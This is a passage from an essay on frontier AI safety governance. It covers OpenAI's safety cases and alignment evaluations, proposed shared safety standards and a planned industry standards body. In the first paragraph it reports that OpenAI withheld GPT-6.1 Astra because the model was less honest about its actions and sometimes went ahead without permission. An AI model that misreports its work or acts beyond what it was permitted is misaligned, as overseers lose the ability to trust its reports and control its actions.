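The same document says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its alignment tests also seem to affect its decisions. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. According to press reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission. But blocking a bad model does not prove that OpenAI then adopted a better method.

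OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) suggests extending the idea to other companies through shared safety standards. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures it has published. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

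Such a body would need an accepted way to judge safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says none exists for the safeguards it covers. The body could also collect the missing data on adoption by asking companies to list, with every safety case, each method the case relies on, who first demonstrated it, the largest test it had passed before the company adopted it, and any alternatives the company had tried and rejected. Companies could report most of this without revealing how their safeguards work.
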